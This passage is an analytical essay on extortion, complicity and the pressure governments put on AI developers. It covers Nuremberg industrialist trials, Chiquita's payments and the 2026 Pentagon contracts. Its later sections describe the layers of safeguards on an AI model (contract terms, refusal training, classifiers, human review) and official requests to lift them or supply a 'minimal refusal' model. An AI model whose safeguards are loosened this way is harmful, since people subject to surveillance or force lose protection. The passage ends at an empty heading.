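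*The Economics of Repeated Extortion* (Choi and Thum 1998) examines firms that expect an official to make further demands after they invest. If the firms have no choice of technology, the official can attract as many of them as before by asking for less at the start. If they can choose, they protect themselves by investing too little in anything they would have to leave behind, which the published version (Choi and Thum 2004) calls a "fly-by-night" strategy. The official's best reply is to make later demands unpredictable, so that firms can't plan around them. An AI developer could follow a fly-by-night strategy by renting computing power or serving customers from abroad, but either choice would leave the host country with less than it could have had.

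Nvidia's dealings with the Trump administration look a little like repeated extortion, because a 25% share of its China sales followed a 15% share. But the larger share came with permission to sell a more valuable product, so it may have been a new bargain rather than a second charge for the old one. An extra charge on the H20 alone, after Nvidia had agreed to 15%, would be much stronger evidence of repeated extortion.

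### Why a government might tolerate bribery but not extortion

Governments often pay inspectors to find violations, which can reduce corruption or make it worse. *Bribery versus extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2010) models an official who can take money from a guilty firm to hide its violation, or threaten an innocent firm with a false report.

If the fine for polluting is 100 and a polluter can pay the inspector 30 to keep quiet, while a clean firm pays nothing, polluting still costs 30. That is too little, but it gives firms some reason to stay clean. If the inspector also takes 30 from clean firms by threatening to invent a violation, a firm pays the same whether or not it pollutes, so it gains nothing by staying clean. A government bonus for each reported violation gives inspectors less reason to accept bribes from polluters, but it also makes their threats against clean firms more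 convincing, because a false report now earns them money. Khalil and colleagues conclude that it can be best for a government to tolerate some bribery to avoid creating extortion, and that it should never allow extortion.

Their result supports legal rules that treat a firm paying for something it is owed more leniently than a firm paying to escape a penalty. The economist Kaushik Basu has gone further and proposed immunity for those who pay for what they are owed. But the model does not justify bribery in general, because its bribes act as a weak penalty on firms that have misbehaved. A developer that pays for a contract is not being penalised for anything, and the model leaves out the rival who loses the contract.

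### What a connection is worth

Trucking studies deal with a market in small bribes. The value of closeness to a head of state is harder to observe because the favours may never be recorded. Fisman (2001), in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, measured it indirectly, using rumours about the health of Suharto, who ruled Indonesia for three decades. Rumours that Suharto was seriously ill spread several times during his last years in office, and each time Fisman compared the share prices of firms that depended heavily on him with those of firms that did not. He looked at the 25 largest industrial groups on the Jakarta stock exchange and found that companies close to the regime lost more value, according to *Political connections*, a summary of the study.

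Rumours that Suharto might die moved share prices less than his death would have, so Fisman had to scale the losses up, using a method described in a 2012 survey paper on corruption. Investment bankers in Jakarta expected the whole market to fall by 20% if Suharto died. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rumour cut the market by 2%, about a tenth of that fall, and that the best-connected firms fell by a further 2.3 points. The full effect on those firms would be ten times as large, or 23%. Fisman's actual estimate was roughly the same, so nearly a quarter of the value of those firms came from their ties to Suharto.

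The figure depends on the bankers' guess and on investors being right about who benefited. It also cannot show how the firms got their connections. Some of the best-known businesses belonged to Suharto's children, who did not need to pay anyone for connections.

Fisman and several colleagues later tried the same method in the United States on companies with ties to Vice President Dick Cheney, who had a history of heart trouble. They found that the ties were worth nothing and took this as a sign that American institutions limited such favours.

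Research on Trump's first term is less reassuring. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, the finance scholars Veljko Fotak, Hye Seung Lee, William Megginson and Jesus Salas studied companies that applied for exemptions from the 2018 tariffs on Chinese goods. Companies that had given more money to Republicans were more likely to get an exemption, and companies that had given to Democrats were less likely. Exemptions make favours easy to give because officials judge each request separately and don't have to change any rule. The same pattern could appear if the government introduces the broader chip tariff that Lutnick has promised.

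The lower success rate of Democratic donors looks like retaliation, but those companies may instead have had fewer contacts in the administration to help with their applications. Companies choose whom to support, so the donors on each side differ in other ways too. This kind of study is still better evidence than Public Citizen's counts of donors with contracts, because it includes companies that applied and failed.

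Repeating it for AI companies after 2025 would be difficult. There are only a few large developers, and some belong to companies whose share prices move for many other reasons. If nearly all of them gave to the same inaugural fund, there are almost no non-donors to compare them with.

### When firms capture the state

In the research discussed so far, officials hold most of the power. Hellman and Kaufmann argue in *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* that the usual picture of an official extorting bribes from defenceless firms is incomplete. They quote Vladimir Putin, who told Russia's business leaders in 2000 that they had largely formed the state themselves and should not "blame the mirror".

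Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2003), in *Seize the state, seize the day*, used a 1999 survey of firms in the former communist countries of Europe and Asia to distinguish administrative corruption, in which firms pay officials to bend existing rules, from state capture, in which firms pay to shape the rules themselves. Some large old firms influenced the rules without paying, through ties inherited from the communist period. The firms that paid for capture were mostly large new ones trying to compete with them. Capture benefited these firms only in countries where it was common, and there it came with weaker property rights for everyone else. Firms also tried to block reforms that would remove the advantages they had gained.

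The survey depends on what managers were willing to say, and it covers states that were writing most of their commercial laws from scratch. But AI law is also new, and the companies that know the most about the technology often help officials write it. This help is usually legal and can be useful, but it begins to look like capture when a company pays an official and gets a rule that suits it and hurts its rivals. A testing requirement that only three companies can afford might be a sensible safety rule or a purchased advantage, and readers may not be able to tell which from its text.

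A firm can also give the state something other than money in return for better treatment. Desai and Olofsgård (2011) studied about 8,000 firms in 40 developing countries and found that politically influential ones faced fewer obstacles from officials. In return, these firms did things of political value for politicians, such as keeping workers they would otherwise have dismissed. Influential firms could earn higher profits even though they invested less and were less productive. A chip company that promises a factory in a politically important place, or a developer that adjusts its chatbot's answers to please officials, may be making a similar trade that will not appear in any list of donations.

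### What applies to large AI developers

Anthropic had the refusal power to turn down an "all lawful uses" term partly because the Pentagon contract was a small part of its business. The supply chain label was a much bigger threat because it reached the company's other customers. In terms of the bargaining example, the Pentagon went from withholding part of the 100 to reducing the 60.

A South African importer who disliked a customs officer's terms in Maputo could send the goods to Durban, where the officer had no authority. By contrast, a single president can reach an American developer's other customers, its chips, its export licences and often its investors. The research therefore probably understates how much a national government can extract from a domestic company, although that company can also use courts, journalists and elections to defend itself, which few truck drivers in Aceh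 could do.

The studies also measure concessions in money. A firm's refusal power limits how much the firm itself will lose, but not how much it will let others lose. Suppose that a ban on surveillance is worth 5 to a developer, in reputation and in staff who would otherwise leave, and that officials could press it for up to 40. If the developer weighs only its own losses, it will give up the ban at once, however much the people under surveillance suffer. Officials who understand this will ask firms to drop safeguards before they ask for cash. Anthropic kept its two bans anyway. Either the bans were worth far more to its business than this example allows, or its leaders cared about them for reasons other than profit.

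The officers in the port and trucking studies kept the money, but much of what Nvidia pays goes to the Treasury, so findings about private bribes may not apply to official revenue. Averages over hundreds of small firms are also a poor guide to a company whose chief executive negotiates directly with the president. Fisman's Indonesian groups are probably the closest match, because so much of their value depended on one leader.

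### The four requests as bargains

Request 1, $10 million for a licence the developer has already earned, is coercive corruption. Whether the developer will pay depends on its alternatives. If the licence opens a market worth $50 million and the developer could earn $45 million by selling the same computing capacity at home, it should refuse. If it could earn only $20 million at home, it has a financial reason to pay, and the official has a reason to ask again when the licence comes up for renewal.

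The payment in request 2, for preference on a new contract, would be collusive. The developer is in the strongest possible position to refuse, because it would lose nothing it already has. If the deal goes ahead, the rival may never learn why it lost the contract.

Request 3, to end the surveillance ban, is not corruption in either sense if no official gains personally, but the bargaining works the same way. The ministry worsens the developer's alternatives by barring ministry contractors from buying from it. The ministry's own alternatives also matter. It loses little by excluding the developer if a rival will supply a similar model without the ban, but if no rival will, its threat may be a bluff.

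The research has less to offer for request 4. The police want a dissident's conversations, not a payment, and the developer can't move its staff out of their reach tonight. It could have used the fly-by-night strategy earlier by serving the country without employing anyone there. With staff there, its only alternative to giving in is to let the police arrest them, and the bargaining table has no figure for their arrest or for what would happen to the dissident.

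## Complicity: helping a state do wrong under pressure

A developer that pays police $50,000 to leave its staff alone mostly harms itself. Few people would blame it for deciding that its employees' safety matters more than its money. If it hands over a dissident's conversations instead, the harm falls on the dissident, who did not agree to it. The threat explains why the developer acted, but it does not give the developer the right to trade away the dissident's safety. So a threat that excuses paying may not excuse helping the state harm other people.

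Some payments harm outsiders too. A bribe for a contract hurts the rival that loses it, and money given to an armed group can pay for weapons. A company that hands over money, data or software to escape a threat has a weaker excuse when doing so harms someone else.

### What makes a helper complicit

The philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that people who "intentionally participate" in a wrong are accountable for what others do in it, even if their own part made no difference (quoted in Pauer-Studer, 2018, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*). He compares this with a picnic where one friend buys the wine and another the cheese. Both can say "we had a picnic" because each bought their part for the shared event. On this view, a developer can't defend itself by saying that a rival would have supplied the model anyway.

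Employees often deny taking part at all. In one of Kutz's examples, a pacifist called Miriam does Defense Department-funded research in a university lab on technology likely to end up in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. Pauer-Studer thinks this reply depends too much on psychology, since some people keep their job and its consequences apart in their minds without strain. Pauer-Studer would instead ask whether Miriam's description of her role is coherent, given what the institution is for. A developer can coherently say that it merely sells a general-purpose model until its engineers start adapting the model to a ministry's watchlists.

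Kutz's account fits willing participants better than frightened ones. A company that gives up a user's data to free its staff intends to hand over the data but does not share the police's aim of catching the user. Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a more useful account of such cases in *On complicity and compromise* (2017). They define complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits, and the helper need not share the wrongdoer's purpose.

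*Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies the account to doctors in fertility clinics that push unproven treatments, and sets out its conditions. The contribution must be neither involuntary nor accidental. The helper must also know, or be at fault for not knowing, that they are contributing and that what they contribute to is wrong. Blame depends on how freely and knowingly the helper acted, how much the help mattered, and how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Help matters more if the wrong could not have happened without it, if it is close to the harm, and if nobody can undo it. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, the person who fires the rifle in an assassination is closer to the harm than the person who obtained it.

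Lepora and Goodin treat voluntariness as a matter of degree. The summary *What is complicity* puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, where helpers at 0 bear no blame and those in between bear some. As a rough illustration, suppose that blame is voluntariness multiplied by harm, and that a threat lowers a company's voluntariness to 0.2. If the company's help does 10 units of harm, its blame is 2. If the help does 1,000 units under the same threat, its blame is 200. Criminal law, by contrast, usually treats duress as either a complete defence or none, which forces judges to draw a line somewhere on this scale.

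A helper can be complicit without having acted wrongly overall. An aid agency that lets a warlord take some of its food may be complicit in what his soldiers do and still be right to stay. Stanbury and colleagues argue that someone in that position owes at least a serious response, such as challenging the wrong, reducing their own part in it, or openly admitting and defending that part.

### Causing, contributing and being linked to harm

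The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the most widely used standard for companies. They are not a treaty, and no court enforces them directly. They classify companies by how they are connected to the harm.

| The company's relation to the harm | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A developer publishes its users' private conversations | Stop, and repair the harm |
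| It contributes to the harm | A developer gives police a dissident's conversations, and they jail the dissident | Stop its own part, use its influence to reduce the rest, and help repair the harm |
| Its products or partners link it to the harm | A police force breaks a developer's rules and uses its model to track protesters | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm, and consider ending the relationship |

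The dissident example resembles one in the UN human rights office's 2012 guide to the Principles, which counts a company as contributing when it gives a government user data that the government uses to prosecute dissidents.

A usage restriction can affect which row a developer falls into. If a customer breaks the developer's rule against mass surveillance, the developer is probably only linked to the surveillance. But if the developer removed the rule at the customer's request, it helped make the surveillance possible and has a much weaker claim that it did not contribute.

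The Principles have no defence of duress. Under the official commentary, a company facing a conflict between local law and human rights should respect those rights as far as the circumstances allow and be able to show what it tried, so pressure excuses the company only to the extent that it limits what the company can do.

### Flick: forced labour and the plea of necessity

Criminal courts have asked how much harm a threat can excuse. At Nuremberg after the Second World War, American judges trying German industrialists used a rule from an old textbook. It excuses a crime if the defendant committed it to avoid a serious and irreparable evil, had no other adequate means of escape, and chose a remedy "not disproportioned to the evil". The "remedy" is the harm the defendant does to the victims, so that harm must be compared with the evil the defendant avoided. Similarly, under the founding treaty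 of the International Criminal Court, a defendant who pleads duress must not have intended to cause a greater harm than the one they were trying to avoid.

Friedrich Flick controlled one of the largest coal and steel groups in Nazi Germany. In 1947 a tribunal tried him and five colleagues, partly for using forced foreign workers, prisoners of war and concentration camp inmates. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949), the state set production quotas, allocated workers through its labour offices and punished managers who obstructed the forced-labour programme, sometimes with death. The prosecutors accepted that the defendants had good reason to fear such punishment.

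The judges upheld the plea of necessity for four of the six, who had taken no active steps to obtain forced workers and faced secret police always ready to punish a refusal. The plea failed for Bernard Weiss and for Flick. Weiss, with Flick's approval, had sought a larger freight-car production quota for one of the group's plants and had then helped to secure Russian prisoners to build the cars. The judges found that the plant's management had initiated this to keep the plant near full capacity, not out of fear. They sentenced Weiss to two and a half years in prison and Flick, whom they also convicted of other crimes, to seven.

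The four successful pleas are hard to reconcile with the textbook rule. The judges quoted the proportionality condition but then discussed mainly the danger to the defendants, without weighing it against what the workers suffered. Evidence that Flick's plants treated forced workers less cruelly than many other plants did may have influenced them.

Flick's defence also used the argument that Kutz rejects. It said the defendants would have become martyrs for nothing if they had refused, because the workers would still have been slaves and someone else would have filled the orders. The prosecutors answered that the evidence did not show that Flick would have let his plants stand idle if he had been free to refuse. Their closing speech is in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VI*, part of an online collection of Holocaust documents.

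The tribunal also convicted Flick and one of the four, Otto Steinbrinck, of financing the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps. Both belonged to a circle of about 40 businessmen and officials who dined together, sometimes with the SS leader Heinrich Himmler. At least half of them gave money, together more than a million Reichsmarks a year. Flick suggested at his trial that belonging to the circle was a kind of insurance. Prosecutors could not prove that any of the money had paid for crimes, but the judges convicted both men because they had kept giving after the SS's crimes must have been common knowledge, and because there was no sign that anyone had forced them. The judges noted that some members had left the circle and "were nevertheless still alive", though none was as prominent as Flick.

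Flick's plea resembles that of a company that gives to a leader's project because it fears what might happen otherwise, though an inaugural fund or a ballroom is nothing like the SS. In his case, fear without a threat from an official did not count as compulsion, and knowing what the recipient was doing was enough to make the gift a crime.

### Krupp: defendants who wanted what the state wanted

Seven months after the Flick judgment, another American tribunal convicted the arms manufacturer Alfried Krupp and ten of his eleven co-defendants of using forced labour. They too had pleaded necessity. According to *The Krupp Trial*, in the same series of law reports, the judges asked whether the threat had actually overpowered each defendant's will, based on what that defendant honestly believed. There was no necessity if the defendant wanted the same thing as the people making the threat. The evidence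 showed the firm's "ardent desire to employ forced labour".

The Krupp judges also weighed the harm the defendants faced against the harm they caused, which the Flick judges had mostly not done. They thought that the worst likely punishment for refusing was that Krupp would lose his plant and the others their jobs. Even in a concentration camp, they said, the defendants would have been no worse off than the thousands of people they exposed every day to starvation and air raids. They also called the difference in numbers between the two groups "thought provoking" (Mazal Library, *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume IX*).

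The hardest defendant to judge was Ewald Loeser, the firm's head of finance. He was already in the underground opposition to Hitler when he joined Krupp in 1937, and he left the firm after disagreeing with some of its policies. The Gestapo arrested him over the 1944 plot against Hitler. The presiding judge, H. C. Anderson, still felt bound to find him guilty, but thought the time he had already spent in custody was punishment enough. Private opposition can reduce a person's blame for helping a state do wrong, even though it does little for the people harmed.

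The defendants hurt their case by claiming both that fear of the Gestapo had forced them to obey and that they had bravely defied it to protect their workers. For example, they said they had backed a company doctor who did not want to carry out a Gestapo order about the pregnancies of workers from eastern Europe. The judges called the two claims a flat contradiction. That seems too harsh as a general rule, because a manager might safely ignore one order and still risk death by closing a factory. But when a company has refused one demand without serious consequences, it needs to explain why it could not refuse the next.

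### Chiquita's payments in Colombia

The American banana company Chiquita said it paid the AUC, a right-wing paramilitary group in Colombia's civil war, because the group threatened violence. In 2007 it pleaded guilty in the United States to dealing with a designated terrorist organisation and agreed to a $25 million fine, according to Claims Journal's *Jury Says Chiquita Brands Must Pay $38M for Colombia Deaths* (2024). On 10 June 2024 a federal jury in Florida ordered it to pay $38.3 million to 16 relatives of people the AUC killed. Jones Day's *U.S. Corporation Found Liable for Complicity in Human Rights Violations in Colombia* (2024) cites reports that no US jury had previously held an American company liable for human rights violations abroad.

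The jurors found that Chiquita had knowingly given the AUC substantial help, creating a foreseeable risk of harm, according to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Corporate Accountability for International Human Rights Violations in US Courts*. They did not have to find that the company wanted anyone dead. They also rejected its plea of duress. The National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified documents, reports that Chiquita failed to persuade them either that the AUC had actually threatened it or that it had "no reasonable alternative" to paying.

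Jurors do not explain their verdicts, but the length of the relationship probably mattered. Michael Evans, an analyst at the archive, had reviewed thousands of the company's internal records and testified about more than 100 payments to the AUC over ten years. Most went through legal self-defence groups that acted as fronts. Unlike a manager who has minutes to decide whether to pay a gunman at the gate, a company that pays for ten years has had time to go to the authorities or leave the area, and the payments have become a routine business expense. The case may not be over. Cohen Milstein, a law firm for the victims' families, said that the court had postponed a second trial so that Chiquita could appeal.

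### The Russian voting app

In September 2021, Apple and Google removed an app run by Alexei Navalny's allies that told voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party's candidate. Navalny wrote from jail that the companies had become President Putin's "accomplices", according to The Moscow Times' *Navalny Accuses Google, Apple of Becoming Putin's 'Accomplices'* (2021).

The companies did not comply at once. Russia's internet regulator ordered them to block the app on 19 August, according to the Russian news site Meduza (2021). On 16 September, the day before voting began, the regulator's deputy head said they might face fines. Interfax's *Smart Voting app removed from Google Play and App Store* (2021) reports that the companies' representatives could not say at a parliamentary meeting that day whether they would comply. The threats to staff were more serious. RFE/RL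 reports that a lawmaker who was also a security service officer had threatened the companies' local employees with prosecution, and Meduza, citing the New York Times, says that officials had named specific Google employees. The app disappeared from both stores on 17 September.

Apple and Google knew what they were helping the authorities do, so on Lepora and Goodin's account they were complicit if suppressing the app was wrong. The Kremlin's spokesman denied that it was wrong and called the removals "compliance with legal requirements". A court ban does not settle whether the suppression was wrong when the courts serve the party trying to win the election.

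Even so, the companies have a better excuse than the industrialists or Chiquita. If the reports are right, specific people faced prison. If the companies had faced only fines, they would have had little excuse. Removing the app made it harder for voters to coordinate, but it did not expose any particular voter to arrest. The companies also kept the removal narrow. NetBlocks (2021), which monitors internet access, found the app still available in the other countries it observed. But the election lasted three days, so restoring the app afterwards could not have repaired the damage, and the accounts of the gravest threats rely on unnamed sources.

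### Did the company do more than the threat required?

In July 1948 a tribunal trying directors of the chemical company IG Farben drew something like a rule from the Flick judgment and other earlier decisions. Defendants cannot plead necessity if they go beyond what an order requires or act on their own initiative. According to the text in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII*, the judges asked whether an order had left the defendant any "moral choice". They noted that Weiss and Flick had sought output beyond the government's quota, and that a French tribunal had convicted the steel magnate Hermann Roechling, who had "lavished advice" on the Nazi government about using people from occupied countries for the war effort. The judges wrote that such men had "embraced the opportunity" and so could not claim necessity.

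A company under threat can do more than the threat requires. Police demand one user's messages, and the company adds a list of the user's contacts. A ministry wants a safeguard lifted for its own staff, and the developer lifts it for every customer. Officials ask a chatbot maker to change an answer about the president, and the company offers to soften its answers about the cabinet too. The company may also keep complying after the danger has passed, for example by keeping a censored app out of its store long after the official who threatened its staff has left office. In each case the threat cannot explain the extra help, so the company must have had another reason for it.

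The test seems to reward firms that pretend. Two developers might both want a ministry's business. One openly supports the ministry and lifts a safeguard. The other protests in a blog post, waits for an ultimatum and then lifts the same safeguard exactly as far as the ultimatum demands. The second looks coerced although it wanted the same outcome, and it may even have hinted to the ministry that it would welcome an ultimatum.

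Paul Hebert, one of the IG Farben judges, raised a similar problem in a separate opinion. He argued that the company's production quotas did not show what the state had forced on it, because IG Farben had largely set them itself. He also gave no weight to the claim that the directors would have preferred German workers, writing that preferring not to commit a crime is "no defense to its commission".

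Hebert's point is a reason to check who wrote the demand. If a developer's own lobbyists helped draft the ministry's requirement, doing exactly what it requires doesn't show reluctance. It also helps to check how much the developer's resistance cost. A public statement costs little, but a lawsuit or a lost contract is expensive, and few firms would pay that much just to look unwilling. But costly resistance can weaken a company's defense, because a prosecutor can say, as the Krupp judges did, that a company able to resist was never really compelled.

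The test therefore works better for refusing excuses than for granting them. A company that did more than the threat required loses its excuse for at least the extra part, and gives others reason to doubt its excuse for the rest. Even if it did only what the threat required, it still has to show that the danger was real, that it had no reasonable way out, and that the harm it helped to cause was not out of proportion. Feigned reluctance can also reduce harm. If a firm hands over one file where an eager firm would hand over ten, fewer people get hurt, whatever its motives.

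None of this applies when the state is doing nothing wrong. A developer that gladly helps police trace a kidnapper is not complicit and needs no excuse.

### Requests 3 and 4

The ministry in request 3 threatens only the developer's sales. Losing the whole plant would not have excused Krupp, and losing a group of customers is a smaller loss. So if the developer drops its surveillance ban and the ministry then uses the model to do wrong, the pressure does not excuse the developer, though it may slightly reduce its blame.

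The ministry's officials can argue that it would do no wrong, because an elected government, answerable to courts and voters, should decide how to watch for terrorists, and a software supplier has no mandate to overrule it. That argument is persuasive for surveillance of suspects with a judge's approval, but much less so for watching a whole population without suspicion, which the ban covers. The developer can hardly plead ignorance, since a ministry that fights to remove a particular ban probably means to do what the ban forbids. If the developer gives in and the ministry starts mass surveillance that violates people's rights, the developer is complicit. Its share of the blame is smaller if rivals sell equally capable models, and larger if it also trains the model for the task or sends engineers to help.

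In request 4, the developer may have done nothing wrong if the police are lawfully investigating a real crime. But if the dissident's only offence is criticism, handing over the conversations makes the developer a close and knowing contributor to the persecution. The disclosure would be the last step before the arrest, and the developer could not undo it.

The developer would not usually have a full excuse. A few nights in a cell for its employees, with lawyers and an embassy trying to get them out, are a lesser harm than years in prison for the dissident. The excuse is stronger if the police are known for torturing prisoners, and stronger still if the conversations reveal little that the police don't already know. Even then, the developer should give only what the police demanded. Adding the dissident's location or the names of friends would put it in the same position as Weiss.

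The answer also depends on who decides. A local employee who unlocks the account while officers stand in the room has a strong personal excuse, and few people would say they ought to have been braver. An executive at head office who approves the transfer from another country does not fear for their own safety. They are choosing between two groups the police may hurt, the local staff and the people exposed by the transfer, and the company put the staff within reach of the police by opening the office.

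## Weakened safeguards and special access

When a government obtains a model with fewer safeguards, the developer may never learn whom officials have used it against, whereas the developer could name a dissident harmed when police obtain their conversations.

### What officials ask for

Developers control a model in several layers. The contract restricts how the model may be used. Developers also train the model to refuse some requests. Separate programs called classifiers scan requests and answers and block some of them, and employees may review what the classifiers flag.

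An "all lawful uses" term overrides every usage restriction at once, whereas a request to drop one restriction leaves the others in place. But the term changes only the contract. The model may still refuse lawful requests, so officials have reason to ask for changes to the other layers of safeguards too. By February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for their unclassified Pentagon work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

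The Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to contract papers that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act (Biddle 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon removed it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The papers therefore show that the Pentagon wanted this wording, but not whether the signed contract included it. Wanting fewer refusals can be legitimate, since a bomb disposal team can't use a model that won't discuss explosives. But "minimal" makes no exception for requests a model ought to refuse.

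| Concession | Can the developer undo it? | Who can see it? | Who bears the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All lawful uses" term | At renewal, but this is harder once rivals accept the term | The two parties, unless someone publishes the contract | People the state watches or attacks |
| Dropping one usage restriction | At renewal | The public, if the developer had advertised the restriction | The people it protected |
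| A model trained to refuse less | Yes, if the developer runs the model; no, if the customer holds a copy | The developer and the model's users | People the users act against, and others if the model leaks |
| Early or exclusive access | It ends when others get the model, but officials keep what they learned | Officials and a few employees | Anyone officials use their lead against |
| User data | No | The state and the developer | The user and the user's contacts |
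| Altered political output | Yes, but not its past influence | Almost nobody outside the developer | Users, and voters in general |

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted all four companies' models on its classified networks, where Anthropic's Claude was the only one of them. An "all lawful uses" term matters mainly on those networks, and Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) describes it as hardly relevant to unclassified work.

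| | xAI | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | By 23 February 2026 | 27 February 2026 | Late April 2026 |
| Permitted uses | "All lawful use" | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Who controls the safeguards | Not public | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, but it must adjust them at the government's request |
| Domestic surveillance | Not public | Bars intentional surveillance of Americans | States that the model "should not be used" for mass surveillance |
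| Source of the terms | A defence official | Excerpts that OpenAI published | Press reports |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the fullest public terms (the title uses the administration's name for the Defense Department). OpenAI lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. To enforce them, it relies on the contract and also supplies the model only through the cloud, not on military devices, involves employees with security clearances in the work, and runs and updates the classifiers that decide which requests the model will answer. If this description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI a kind of control that it had called dangerous when Anthropic had it. Emil Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might alter Claude in the middle of an operation, yet OpenAI can change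 its own model's classifiers.

The contract's limits are weaker than the red lines. It stops OpenAI's model from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen it. However, the only dated policy in the published excerpt is a 2023 directive. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in a letter to Hegseth, quotes it as requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is not the same as requiring human control of each strike. The cloud-only rule probably protects more because it keeps the model off the drone itself, although a model in a data centre could still help choose targets.

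On 2 March, after public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause on surveillance to their agreement. The clause covers data bought from commercial brokers. OpenAI says that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement. But the clause forbids only "deliberate" tracking and "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon's agreements allow incidental surveillance, in which the government collects Americans' data while looking for something else.

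Google's terms appear to be weaker. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* reports that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that Google would have to remove a technical safeguard if it stopped the government from doing something lawful (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Bullock also warned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine its assurances.

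Outsiders still cannot check most of this. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of the four companies' contracts, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI's amendment of 27 February provides for its engineers to work inside the military, including in "warfighting support settings", and that the government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The Google and xAI papers have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, which might include one.

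The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced on 1 May that eight companies would supply AI to classified networks for "lawful operational use". They were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and a startup called Reflection. The department said it wanted to avoid depending on one vendor. In July, Warren complained that the department had given Congress no meaningful details of the contracts.

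### Why the companies signed

OpenAI gave two main reasons for its deal: the US military needs strong models because its potential adversaries are adopting AI, and OpenAI wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the developers. It said it had asked officials to offer every developer the same terms and had told them that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk. Sam Altman later apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic". Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). But in February Google left a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reports. xAI did not answer Axios' questions for *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok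 in classified systems* (2026), so its reasons are unknown.

None of the three has publicly claimed that officials threatened it. But the Pentagon had shown what happened to a company that refused, and the Indonesian truck drivers paid at checkpoints without being asked because they had seen what happened to drivers who refused. The dates suggest different mixtures of fear and ambition. When xAI signed, the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic but not yet punished it, so a rival's likely exclusion was mostly an opportunity. Google signed two months after the punishment, when it had more reason to be afraid. OpenAI signed within hours of the punishment and could have had both motives. The best evidence would be the changes each side proposed during the talks, which Warren asked for, particularly if they showed that the Pentagon had offered another company a limit that it denied to Anthropic.

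### Who should decide what is lawful

Many defenders of the Pentagon think a supplier should not make these decisions at all. In an opinion piece, Leamer (2026) argues that companies never had a veto over how the military used radar, jet engines and GPS, and that elected leaders, unlike contractors, answer to voters. Hegseth has taken a similar view, according to Tech Policy Press. A senior official also raised a practical objection, telling Axios that surveillance and autonomous weapons both have large grey areas, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with Anthropic or have Claude unexpectedly block one.

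Critics reply that a rule of "all lawful uses" prevents only what the law already forbids. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that the US government can legally buy huge amounts of personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it, which could amount to mass surveillance. The police would normally need a warrant to collect some of the same information directly. Warren notes that no law forbids the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* argues that what counts as "lawful" may depend on classified legal opinions, and that a company cannot check how the military uses a model on a classified network.

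Gaps in the law do not by themselves give a company the right to fill them. Schneier on Security's *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* concludes that the public should pass new restrictions on military AI instead of relying on a company's scruples. That is the right long-term answer, but Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Congress was far from passing any. Legislators also cannot easily regulate contracts they have not seen. Until they act, limits set by companies are often the only ones available.

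The comparison with jet engines also conflates the power to control how a product is used with the power to refuse to sell it. An engine maker cannot decide in mid-flight which missions its engine will fly, and the military has good reason not to want a supplier that can. But an engine maker can decline to sell, and so can a developer. One argument published in Lawfare is that companies should not constrain the government through the design of their products, but may refuse work they object to and lose the business. In February a refusal by Anthropic came close to a veto because, as officials admitted, the other developers were behind it in specialised government uses. Once the Pentagon had eight other suppliers, Anthropic could still withhold Claude but could no longer keep the military from having AI.

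### When officials ask for more safeguards

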